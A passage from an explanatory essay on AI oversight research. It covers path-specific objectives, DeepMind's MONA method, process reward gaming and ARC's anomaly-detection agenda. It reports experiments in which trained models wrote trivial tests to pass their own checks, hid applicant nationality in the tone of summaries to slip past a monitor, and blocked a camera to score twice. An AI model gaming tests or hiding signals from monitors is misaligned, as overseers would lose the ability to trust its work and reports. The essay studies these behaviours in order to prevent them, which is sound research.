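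Farquhar and colleagues also made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average to 1.43 points. They regard this as a good feature, since the agent responds to changes in its surroundings without having tried to cause them. An agent trained this way won't push anyone into the river to get the ice cream, but the objective gives it no reason to rescue someone who falls in.

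The second experiment used a simulated recommendation service that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and small neural networks choose what to show. Each click is worth 1 point. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and users become more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, the simulation replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best, which favours networks that have made their users easier to predict.

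Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate but not loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good recommendations. They then changed the score that decided which networks to copy, calculating it with tastes at a default value. They tried three defaults:

- the tastes users had at the start;
- the tastes users would have developed if an alternative policy had recommended articles at random;
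- tastes that moved slightly towards each user's favourite topic at every step.

All three slowed the drift in tastes by a similar amount over 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 runs, though the second did marginally better. The networks stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

The new objective removed the reward for changing users' tastes, but their tastes still drifted. Even random recommendations shifted them, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shifts them faster, since it keeps showing users the same topics.

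### What the overseer has to know

A path-specific objective requires a causal graph, and in real settings it is often unclear which variables the graph should include. The system can still act through any variable left out. For example, marking the vault's camera as delicate does not help if the system can rewrite the files where the recorder stores the pictures. Some variables, such as a person's beliefs, are hard to observe. Deciding which variables are delicate can also be a moral question.

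The default values must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the overseer is scoring. If they do, the system can influence them and the incentive returns. In the extreme case, the overseer fills in whatever values the system's own behaviour produces, and the method becomes ordinary training.

Experiments cannot measure most path-specific effects that extend over more than one step. Suppose that an article makes a user more likely to come back tomorrow. The return visit brings more clicks, which should count. It also exposes the user to more articles, which change the user's tastes, and clicks gained through that change should not count. To compute the score, the overseer needs to know how many clicks would come from a user who returned but whose tastes developed as if they had stayed away. No experiment can produce such a user, so an overseer working in the real world has to approximate.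 A simulator can compute the number, because it can include the return visit when calculating clicks and leave it out when calculating tastes, but the accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

Even a perfect calculation does not prevent side effects. The method is safe only if the delicate variables are "stable", which means that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut under random fumbling. The program that computes the reward may be stable if it is well isolated, and they think political opinions might be too, since most people already withstand influence from many directions. The tastes in their simulation were not stable. A real recommender would have the same problem if the articles a user found most interesting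 also happened to radicalise them. Ward and colleagues make a similar point about echo chambers. Adding an impact measure could address these side effects, but it would bring back some of the bad incentives.

Researchers can show that a variable is unstable by finding one natural behaviour that does damage, but proving that one is stable is an open problem.

Several earlier proposals are special cases of this framework, including Taylor's 2016 suggestion that an agent could maximize a quantity while ignoring its influence through some channel, and decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020 to prevent tampering with feedback. In decoupled approval, the system takes one action but receives feedback on another, drawn separately from the same policy. If the action it takes breaks the rating device so that everything gets full marks, those marks go to whichever action was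 drawn for rating, so the action that broke the device gets no special credit.

### MONA

A path-specific objective cuts the routes through particular variables, so the overseer must foresee which variables a system might misuse. *MONA*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, proposes a method that does not require this. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts the routes through later rewards by giving an action no credit for them.

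Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. This training aims to prevent multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps, none of them enough alone. For example, covering a camera earns nothing at the time but can allow a later theft to earn a high reward. In a single-step hack, one bad action earns a high reward directly, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then gives it a good rating.

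Ordinary reinforcement learning, or training from reward, chooses the action *a* in the current state *s* to maximize

*r*(*s*, *a*) + E[sum of later rewards]

The second term passes credit back from the theft to the covering of the camera. MONA replaces it:

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The system can still learn to take preparatory steps, but only if the overseer can see in advance that they will be useful.

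Farquhar and colleagues apply the same graph test to MONA. When the system chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not over any later state or reward. It can therefore still gain by making its present action look better than it is. But it gains nothing from preparing a hack that increases later rewards, unless the preparation itself wins approval. The overseer only has to rate the preparation below an honest alternative, perhaps just because it looks odd, and doesn't have to detect the hack.

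### Three test environments

The researchers built three environments in which ordinary training would lead to multi-step hacks. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same supervision and differed only in how they treated later rewards.

The first environment was a programming task for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. The model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Training rewarded valid and correct tests, but not tests that covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model repeated one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting task, its tests all used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function.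 Ordinary training produced the higher measured reward in ten runs of each method, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The second environment involved loan applications. The model summarised each application and then made a decision from its summary alone. A second model checked the summary and penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had arranged the invented data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, whereas cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average without using nationality was

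0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

MONA reached roughly that score. Ordinary training exceeded it, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The ordinarily trained model hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then rejected the English applicant. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's score hardly changed.

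The monitor seems not to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, so it explored other ways of passing the information on.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is closest to the vault. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for every box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box enter the hole. By pushing one box in front of the camera first, the agent can get both boxes into the hole and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final figures from the data that the DeepMind researchers released:

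| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, and doesn't work only because the agent never happens to try blocking the camera.

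These are small environments designed to bring out the difference, and the overseer in Camera Dropbox was unusually well informed because the researchers computed its approval from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent sometimes had to consider more future steps to solve the task. Looking further ahead also makes blocking the camera worthwhile, so a poor overseer may have to accept some risk of hacking to get a useful agent.

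Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, why training with it did not produce trivial tests in the programming task. A trivial test can be correct, so a reward for correctness alone should favour it as much as a thorough one. Lindner agreed that such a reward would not push the model towards either kind, and that the outcome would depend on what the model tended to write at the start. The model that rated the tests was told to judge only correctness, but he suspected that it also gave slightly higher ratings to more comprehensive tests. The team had not run the experiment with a rater that judged correctness alone.

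Lindner argued that this makes the rater more like a human, who may not spot a hack but will find ten identical tests strange. That seems reasonable, but it means MONA's success here probably depended on a preference nobody had asked the rater to have. For a more capable system, the question is whether the first step of a hack will usually look at least slightly worse to the overseer than honest work.

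MONA also did not prevent the single-step hack in the programming task. A model could write good tests and then a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. This happened occasionally, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage it. Lindner thinks such hacks are easier to find and fix because a system can do less in one step. How much easier depends on the size of the step. If a step is long enough for the system to do serious damage, preventing multi-step hacks may not be enough.

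### Where the approval comes from

MONA can fail if the overseer sees how an action turns out before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan environment. A separate copy of the model, which training did not change, read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision determined the summary's approval. The model under training soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries again, because the tone influenced the other copy's decisions. MONA's short horizon did not prevent this, because the approval now depended on what happened next.

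A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders might notice that a summary contained a hidden signal and correctly predict that it would score highly. The overseer would then approve the summary because of its market price, without learning about the signal. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not an accurate forecast of the reward it will earn.

MONA will normally earn less measured reward than ordinary training because it does not try to maximize total reward. This did not matter in the test environments, where the extra reward came from hacks. But an overseer would also withhold approval from good ideas that it could not understand. The standard example is the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later considered it brilliant.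 MONA would have had great difficulty learning it.

How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. If the overseer's approval exactly matched the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA would find that policy. If it matched the expected future reward under an expert's policy, the trained system would do at least as well as the expert. Human approval isn't guaranteed to match either, but the second result shows that MONA can in principle improve on imitating the expert.

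Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the difference between these probabilities. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath acknowledges that this is weak evidence for safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The runs also lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once.

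In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead, because those systems were weak and people used them where little was at stake. They made an exception for cases in which even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. They warn that rewarding a system for passing an imperfect monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor cannot detect.

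### Rewarding the steps or the answer

The idea of giving feedback on each step predates MONA. When language models learn to solve math problems, an outcome reward scores the final answer, and a process reward scores the steps of the written solution. If two mistakes cancel out to give a correct answer, an outcome reward reinforces both.

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Outcome feedback needed fewer labels to get correct final answers. Feedback on the steps, or something that approximated it, helped when the reasoning also had to be correct. The researchers suggest outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback in most other cases. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), *Let's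 Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) showed that process supervision can be highly effective for mathematical reasoning.

Step rewards are not enough to prevent hacking. In the MONA experiments, the models with ordinary training also received a reward at each step, and they still learned to write trivial tests and hide nationality. As long as training credits earlier steps for later rewards, a system gains from steps that look good and also set up a high final score.

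Step rewards can also go wrong within a single solution. People are expensive, so developers usually train a process reward model to judge the steps. Given the problem *x* and the solution so far, it estimates the probability *q* that step *z*ₜ is correct. One possible reward is the logarithm of that probability:

*r*ₜ = log *q*(*z*ₜ is correct | *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ)

This reward is never positive, so when training adds up the rewards for each step, the total depends on how the solution is divided. Ten steps that each have a 0.9 probability of being correct total about −1.05. If the same solution is written as one step, also with a 0.9 probability, it scores about −0.11.

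*ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models found this kind of loophole during training. When the reward included the average score of the steps, models broke simple operations into many steps, which raised the proportion marked correct. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one scores 75%, but splitting the correct steps into nine raises the score to 90%. Under another scheme, models put the whole solution into a single step to score one out of one. Some models instead ended their answer with an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The judge marked that problem and gave full marks, while the models' accuracy on the test fell almost to zero.

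In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. They tried two publicly available reward models. With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With a reward model from the Qwen family, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen reward model looks for the first wrong step, and that sentence contains no mistake.

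To find out what Skywork was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. Before training, it had been 0.246. The share of the improvement that depended on wording was therefore

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 43%

Before this experiment, style seemed to have almost no effect on either judge's scores. Rewording ordinary solutions usually changed them by less than 0.1. The large effect of wording on Skywork's scores became apparent only after a model had trained against it. Similarly, the Qwen judge had withstood a direct search for strings of words that would raise its scores, but a model still learned to exploit it through training. Testing a judge on a fixed set of examples may be a poor guide to how reliable it will be as a training reward.

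The base model could solve hardly any of these problems, so gaming the judge was easier than learning to solve them honestly. The researchers also gave no reward for correct answers, and they recommend combining process and outcome checks. Even so, neither judge was reliable on its own.

The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques resembling human ones. In long training runs, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell, because it was repeating the same critique. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that web agents rewarded for each step may keep filling in form fields without ever submitting the form.

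The obvious fix of rewarding steps only when the agent achieves the final goal would leave an untrained agent with little to learn from, because it almost always fails. The guide suggests rewarding safety and correct structure even when the agent fails, and rewarding efficiency only when it succeeds. Rewards for progress should depend on the state of the web page, not on the commands the agent issued. In the terms used for the vault, this moves the check from what the agent appears to be doing to the link between its action and the page.

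*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) addresses a similar weakness in software agents. A judge that looks for repeated attempts to fix a bug might reward an agent that runs the same test several times and changes nothing. The paper proposes a set of simple programs that check for known tricks, such as repeated or empty commands, and score each step 0 or −1. Because these programs never give a positive score, an agent cannot gain reward by passing their checks, but they catch only the tricks that someone has listed.

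*What Broke & Why* goes further and favours removing the learned judge altogether. The system writes its own answer, and training compares the probability it gave each word or word piece with the probability a trusted teacher model would have given. This leaves no separate judge to fool, but the method is only as good as the teacher.

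## Explaining normal behaviour and testing whether the explanation still holds

Rewards for steps and MONA's approval both depend on what an overseer can see in a plan. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to reveal information that it has computed but that its output does not show, such as the fact that a camera in the vault has been doctored.

Because training alone may not produce an honest reporter, the Alignment Research Center had turned almost entirely to another strategy by late 2022. The plan was to explain why the predictor forecasts an intact diamond in trusted cases, then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new forecast of an intact diamond.

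A picture of a diamond is a very specific pattern of millions of pixels, which leaves a lot to explain. Cameras at different angles show consistent views of the diamond, and the picture hardly changes from one frame to the next. A network with random weights would practically never produce this pattern, so something in the trained weights must be responsible.

The center suggests testing the strategy in the Game of Life, a simpler world made of a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Two sensors each watch one cell. In every trusted case where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) has passed over both cells. In a new case, two separate gliders might hit the sensors with the same timing. The readings would be identical, but the explanation from the trusted cases would not apply.

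### The quantity to explain

Let *f*(*x*) be a number computed from the model's output on input *x*, such as the forecast probability that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted set, *f* varies around its average, E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, the overseer wants to know how much of the deviation

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on the trusted set.

Suppose the average forecast is 0.6 and the forecast for a new plan is 1.0, a deviation of 0.4. If the guard's usual patrol accounts for 0.38 of this, normal reasons explain 95% of the deviation. If the patrol accounts for only 0.02 and the rest comes from a calculation that never mattered before, normal reasons explain 5%, and the overseer should be suspicious.

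Xu gave Filan an example of ordinary anomaly detection, in which a factory measures its widgets and rejects any that are several standard deviations from the average. The factory tests the product, whereas the center wants to test how the model arrived at its output. A model may process a very strange input in the usual way, or an ordinary-looking one in a new way.

### Arguments that stay open to revision

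All of this requires a definition of "explain". A proof that a large network will forecast a stable diamond would be more than enough, but nobody expects to find one. Running the network on many samples shows how often it makes that forecast, but not why.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for something in between, which they call a heuristic argument. Its main ingredient is a default guess. If nothing is known about how two quantities *X* and *Y* are related, one presumes that they are independent and estimates

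E[*XY*] ≈ E[*X*] · E[*Y*]

Anyone who later notices a relation between them can revise the estimate.

Mathematicians already reason like this about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, so the default guess is that *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(ln *N*)². But if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The default guess is the same for *x* and *x* + 1, but mathematicians abandon it once they notice that one of the two numbers must be even.

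A proof has to rule out every possible hidden relation, while a heuristic argument accounts only for the relations found so far. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the hope that a thorough search for such relations can lead to robust conclusions.

To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have. For example, its guess for a sum should equal the sum of its guesses for the parts, and repeating an argument should not change its guess. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes also requiring that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. This resembles the condition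 in informed oversight that an agent must not be able to tell when its overseer's estimate will be too high.

An explanation can also be correct but useless. One can "explain" why a circuit with *n* input bits always outputs 1 by checking all 2ⁿ inputs, but then every one of those checks looks like a separate coincidence. Christiano and colleagues therefore sketch a score for an explanation π of a behaviour φ:

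log(probability of φ given π) − length of π

A good explanation makes the behaviour unsurprising without being long. They consider this exact formula too crude, because some steps of an explanation are more surprising than others.

### Means and covariances in a small circuit

A circuit with three random input bits shows how such an estimate works. Each of *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ is 1 half the time. The circuit below computes the same function as an example that Christiano and colleagues use:

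- *p* = *z*₁ OR *z*₂
- *q* = *z*₁ XOR *z*₃, which is 1 when the two bits differ
- *r* = *z*₂ OR *z*₃
- *A* = *p* AND *q*
- *B* = *q* AND *r*
- output = *A* XOR *B*

Of the eight possible inputs, only (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give an output of 1, so the true average is 2/8, or 16/64.

We can estimate this from the means, without trying the inputs. *p* and *r* are each 1 with probability 3/4, and *q* is 1 with probability 1/2. If we assume every gate is independent, *A* and *B* each have a mean of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The estimated output is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, nearly twice the true value.

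The estimate is too high because *A* and *B* both depend on *q* and so tend to be 1 together, in which case the output is 0. The calculation needs their covariance:

E[output] = E[*A*] + E[*B*] − 2(E[*A*] · E[*B*] + Cov(*A*, *B*))

The estimate changes as one takes more of the circuit's structure into account:

| Relations included so far | Cov(*A*, *B*) | Estimated output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30/64 |
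| *A* and *B* share *q* | 9/64 | 12/64 |
| *p* and *r* share *z*₂ | 11/64 | 8/64 |
| *p*, *q* and *r* have a three-way relation | 7/64 | 16/64 |

In the third row, a true observation makes the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen sometimes even with an ideal estimator, and warn that someone looking for misleading arguments will usually find some.

The last correction comes from a relation among all three gates. When *z*₁ and *z*₃ differ, *p* and *r* can both be 1 only if *z*₂ is 1. Covariances between pairs of gates miss this because *q* is uncorrelated with both *p* and *r*. Statisticians describe such relations with cumulants. The first-order cumulant is the mean, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure three-way relations.

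An explanation of the circuit's average output is, in effect, a list of the relations that affect that output. The center hoped to compile a similar list for a network's behaviour on the trusted set. If the network's output on a new input depended on a relation missing from the list, the explanation would not account for that output.

### Which reasons the overseer can count on

A real network will probably predict an intact diamond for many reasons, and the overseer may not know which are bad. Even a carefully prepared trusted set could include a little tampering. The Alignment Research Center proposes a rule that allows for this.

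The overseer picks a small number ε that is larger than the total share of trusted cases that bad reasons could account for. The good reasons must then account for at least 1 − ε of the cases. Any set of reasons that reaches this threshold is "plausibly good", meaning that it could be the complete set of good reasons. For a new case, the overseer finds the plausibly good set *S* that explains the least:

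score(*x*\*) = minimum over plausibly good *S* of the share of the effect on *x*\* that *S* explains

A low score means that the diamond may appear safe for a bad reason, so the overseer rejects the plan.

Suppose ε = 0.005, so that a set must cover 99.5% of the trusted cases, and the reasons divide up as follows:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Most that a set can cover without it | Verdict on a new case |
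|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempts a theft | 0.700 | 0.300 | Accept |
| A guard stops the thief | 0.298 | 0.702 | Accept |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.001 | 0.999 | Flag |
| A new defence stops the thief | 0.001 | 0.999 | Flag |

No set can reach 0.995 coverage without "guard", so every plausibly good set explains a new case in which the guard stops a thief, and that case scores 1 and passes. The set containing only "no theft" and "guard" covers 0.998, so it is plausibly good, but it explains neither tampering nor the new defence, so both score 0.

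Changing ε does not help, because the rule uses only how common a reason is, and the two rare reasons here are equally rare. If ε is below 0.001, every plausibly good set must include both reasons, so the overseer accepts tampering along with the defence. If ε is 0.001 or more, the overseer flags both.

It also depends on how finely the explanation divides the reasons. Suppose the guard has 100 routines, each responsible for 0.298% of the trusted cases. A set can omit any one of them and still cover more than 99.5%, so the overseer would flag every routine, even though together they account for almost 30% of normal cases. The center acknowledges this kind of false alarm and considers it manageable. An overseer could make ε smaller, which requires a cleaner trusted set, or ask the system for a range of plans whose reasons occur in roughly their normal proportions.

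There must also be limits on what counts as a set of reasons. The center wants choosing a set to be like choosing terms from a sum. If one could include or exclude individual cases at will, one could always construct a plausibly good set that left out the new case, and no new case would ever pass.

### Using two sensors to accept the new defence

To separate the new defence from tampering, the center turns its idea of tracing the camera and the pressure plate back to their first common cause into a constraint on explanations. An explanation is now a list of causal links, and the overseer considers only lists that meet two conditions:

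- On the trusted set, the list accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases in which both sensors report a diamond.
- On the new case, it accounts for the camera's reading and for the plate's reading, each taken separately.

Among these lists, the overseer looks for the one that explains the least of the *agreement* between the sensors on the new case.

With the same four reasons as before, the conditions work out like this:

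| Link | If someone tampers | If a new defence stops the thief |
|---|---|---|
| New defence → diamond safe | Optional | Required, to explain each reading |
| Diamond safe → camera, diamond safe → plate | Required by the trusted set | Required by the trusted set |
| Variance of "diamond safe" → covariance of the sensors | Required by the trusted set | Required by the trusted set |
| Tampering → camera, tampering → plate | Required, to explain each reading | Optional |
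| Variance of tampering → covariance of the sensors | Optional | Optional |
| **Does every list explain the agreement?** | **No, so flag** | **Yes, so accept** |

Tampering causes only 0.1% of the joint reports in the trusted set, so a list can omit the link from tampering to the sensors' covariance and stay within ε. Any list that stays within ε must include the link from the diamond to that covariance, because this link accounts for nearly all of the sensors' agreement on the trusted set. The new defence is as rare as tampering, but it affects the sensors only by keeping the diamond safe, so the link from the diamond covers it.

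The circuit calculation keeps means and covariances separate, as this constraint requires, but the center has not shown that the constraint works for a trained network.

### From detecting anomalies to estimating rare failures

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ELK as philosophically sensible but hard to translate into experiments on current models. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on its work in 2024 lists low probability estimation as a use for heuristic estimators, alongside mechanistic anomaly detection. Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model will do something very rare.

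In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a goal that is easier to measure. The center's *Competing with sampling* introduces the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in the same computing time. The explanation may be about as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, because only the algorithm has to use it.

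Understanding a system's structure can greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate how often a rare event occurs. Suppose a program for detecting catastrophes raises an alarm only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of an alarm is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate their probabilities separately with about three million samples in total.

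The center also requires the algorithm to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, the algorithm must not assume that the network will behave on unchecked inputs as it does on checked ones. Suppose a structural argument gives a network's average output as 0, and the algorithm then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the argument connects those 100 inputs to the rest. This matters because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone checks.

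Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for one class of networks. These are multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, with random weights and many units per layer. Their method follows the cumulants of the activations from layer to layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix *W* turns the means μ into *W*μ and the covariance matrix Σ into *W*Σ*W*ᵀ. Each unit then applies a nonlinear function φ. If the inputs *Z*ᵢ and *Z*ⱼ to two units follow a joint normal distribution, the covariance of their outputs is

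Cov(φ(*Z*ᵢ), φ(*Z*ⱼ)) = *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ · Cov(*Z*ᵢ, *Z*ⱼ) + ½*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ · Cov(*Z*ᵢ, *Z*ⱼ)² + …

where *s* is the average slope of φ over the unit's inputs and *c* is its average curvature. A common choice of φ replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, its average slope is 0.5 and its average curvature about 0.4, so an input covariance of 0.1 becomes an output covariance of about 0.025 + 0.001 = 0.026. The full method can also track third- and fourth-order cumulants.

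Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and when high accuracy is needed, sampling takes longer than their method by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial choices of φ. In experiments with 256 units per layer and the same amount of arithmetic for each method, their best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when it had four. With eight hidden layers, tracking fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

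The new method did especially well on rare events. With enough compute for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,695. With the same compute, the new method's relative error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

These guarantees apply only to random weights, whereas an overseer needs to know about trained networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, and this worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights were no longer random. *Low probability estimation*, by Jacob Hilton's team at the center, reports earlier experiments on trained language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals did better than plain sampling but worse than more sophisticated methods that did not use them.

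The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks. It has not yet met its own standard for trained networks. In the discussion under Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced his return to lead the center, he acknowledged that the center could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He said that explaining those in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained models, would be a huge milestone.

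### A former researcher's objections

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi (2025) explains why he became sceptical of the agenda after working at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. His biggest worry is facts that a network has absorbed from its training data. For example, the language model GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The full explanation involves American history, which is not in the network, so an explanation of the network must at some point accept the link between the two words as a brute fact. But if it may also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, it provides no protection against deception.

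Matolcsi also doubts that an automated search for explanations would cover the right things first. Suppose a model has learnt that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the theory that connects them. A search for the best explanation might rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used, and run out of computing time before reaching anything related to deception.

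One reply was that ordinary training already solves a similar problem, since it somehow settles which facts a network memorises and which it derives from others. A search for explanations could perhaps work the same way. Matolcsi objected that training does not reliably remove scheming, and that the search would have to explain any scheming even when it did not affect the model's performance.

In 2026 someone who had just returned to the center, evidently Christiano, gave a bolder reply. The center now expects to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For example, it should be able to work out how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, more accurately than it could by playing many games. It would need brute facts only to describe data from the outside world, and the method would favour simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack" over ones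 such as "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. The center would also not need to choose which behaviours to explain, because it would build up a single explanation during training, about as large as the network, that covered all of the network's learned structure.

This answers Matolcsi's objection by making the task much larger. If such a plan fails, the failure is easier to show, which is an advantage according to the reply, but the center does not yet have a trained network on which to demonstrate the plan. Another member of the center agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic use would have to deal with facts learned from real data, and listed false alarms in anomaly detection among the most serious objections.

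Matolcsi also raised a problem with explanations that rely on somebody's goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. But "the system is competent and its goal is to show a diamond on camera" fits both tampering and honest protection. If the vault's system hires people or builds another AI to do the work, explaining the result by their goals has the same weakness. The 2026 reply accepted this and said the center's plan does not guarantee the alignment of systems that an aligned AI might build.

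### What became of anomaly detection

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one researcher's personal view of work at the Alignment Research Center. The center currently plans to watch a network during training, record structure as it forms, and use this to estimate how often the finished model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. The researcher lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he cannot say how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the idea is mostly on hold while they try to understand why models perform well.

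Christiano defends that order of work in *Returning to ARC* because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one for a neural network is not much harder than training the network. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

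Good estimates could partly replace an anomaly detector. In Christiano's account, if a chess program stopped trying to win, an estimator would lower its estimate of the program's chance of winning, though it would never report that the program had stopped trying. Similarly, an overseer could ask for the probability that investigating some incident would turn up something terrible, and that probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over.

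That would not help if the takeover left nothing for an investigation to find, as in a vault where every sensor and every witness reports a diamond. The overseer would then have to ask about the diamond itself. Christiano still hopes to define its presence as whatever causes certain regularities in the observations, but says this is far from a complete story.

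## Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart

Explaining why a diamond appears on camera helps an overseer only if there is a fast way to separate an honest picture from a faked one. The two could arise quite differently inside the predictor, and yet no practical calculation might reveal which process was at work. In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano examines the hope that this never happens. Put informally, the conjecture is:

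*If two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can each make f(x) = 1, an efficient algorithm can determine which of them did so for a given x.*

In the vault example, *x* is a plan, and *f*(*x*) = 1 means that the predictor predicts the camera will show an intact diamond. "Efficient" excludes algorithms that would take astronomically longer than running *f*. "Sufficiently distinct" has no exact definition yet.

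The center's preferred plan is to define distinct mechanisms, show that an efficient algorithm can always separate them, and show that sensor tampering always counts as distinct from normal operation. An overseer could manage with less, since checking the vault might still be possible if the conjecture failed only for an unusual case in number theory. But no efficient check on the predictor could reliably accept the lock and reject the doctored camera if the conjecture failed for tampering.

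### Primes and Carmichael numbers

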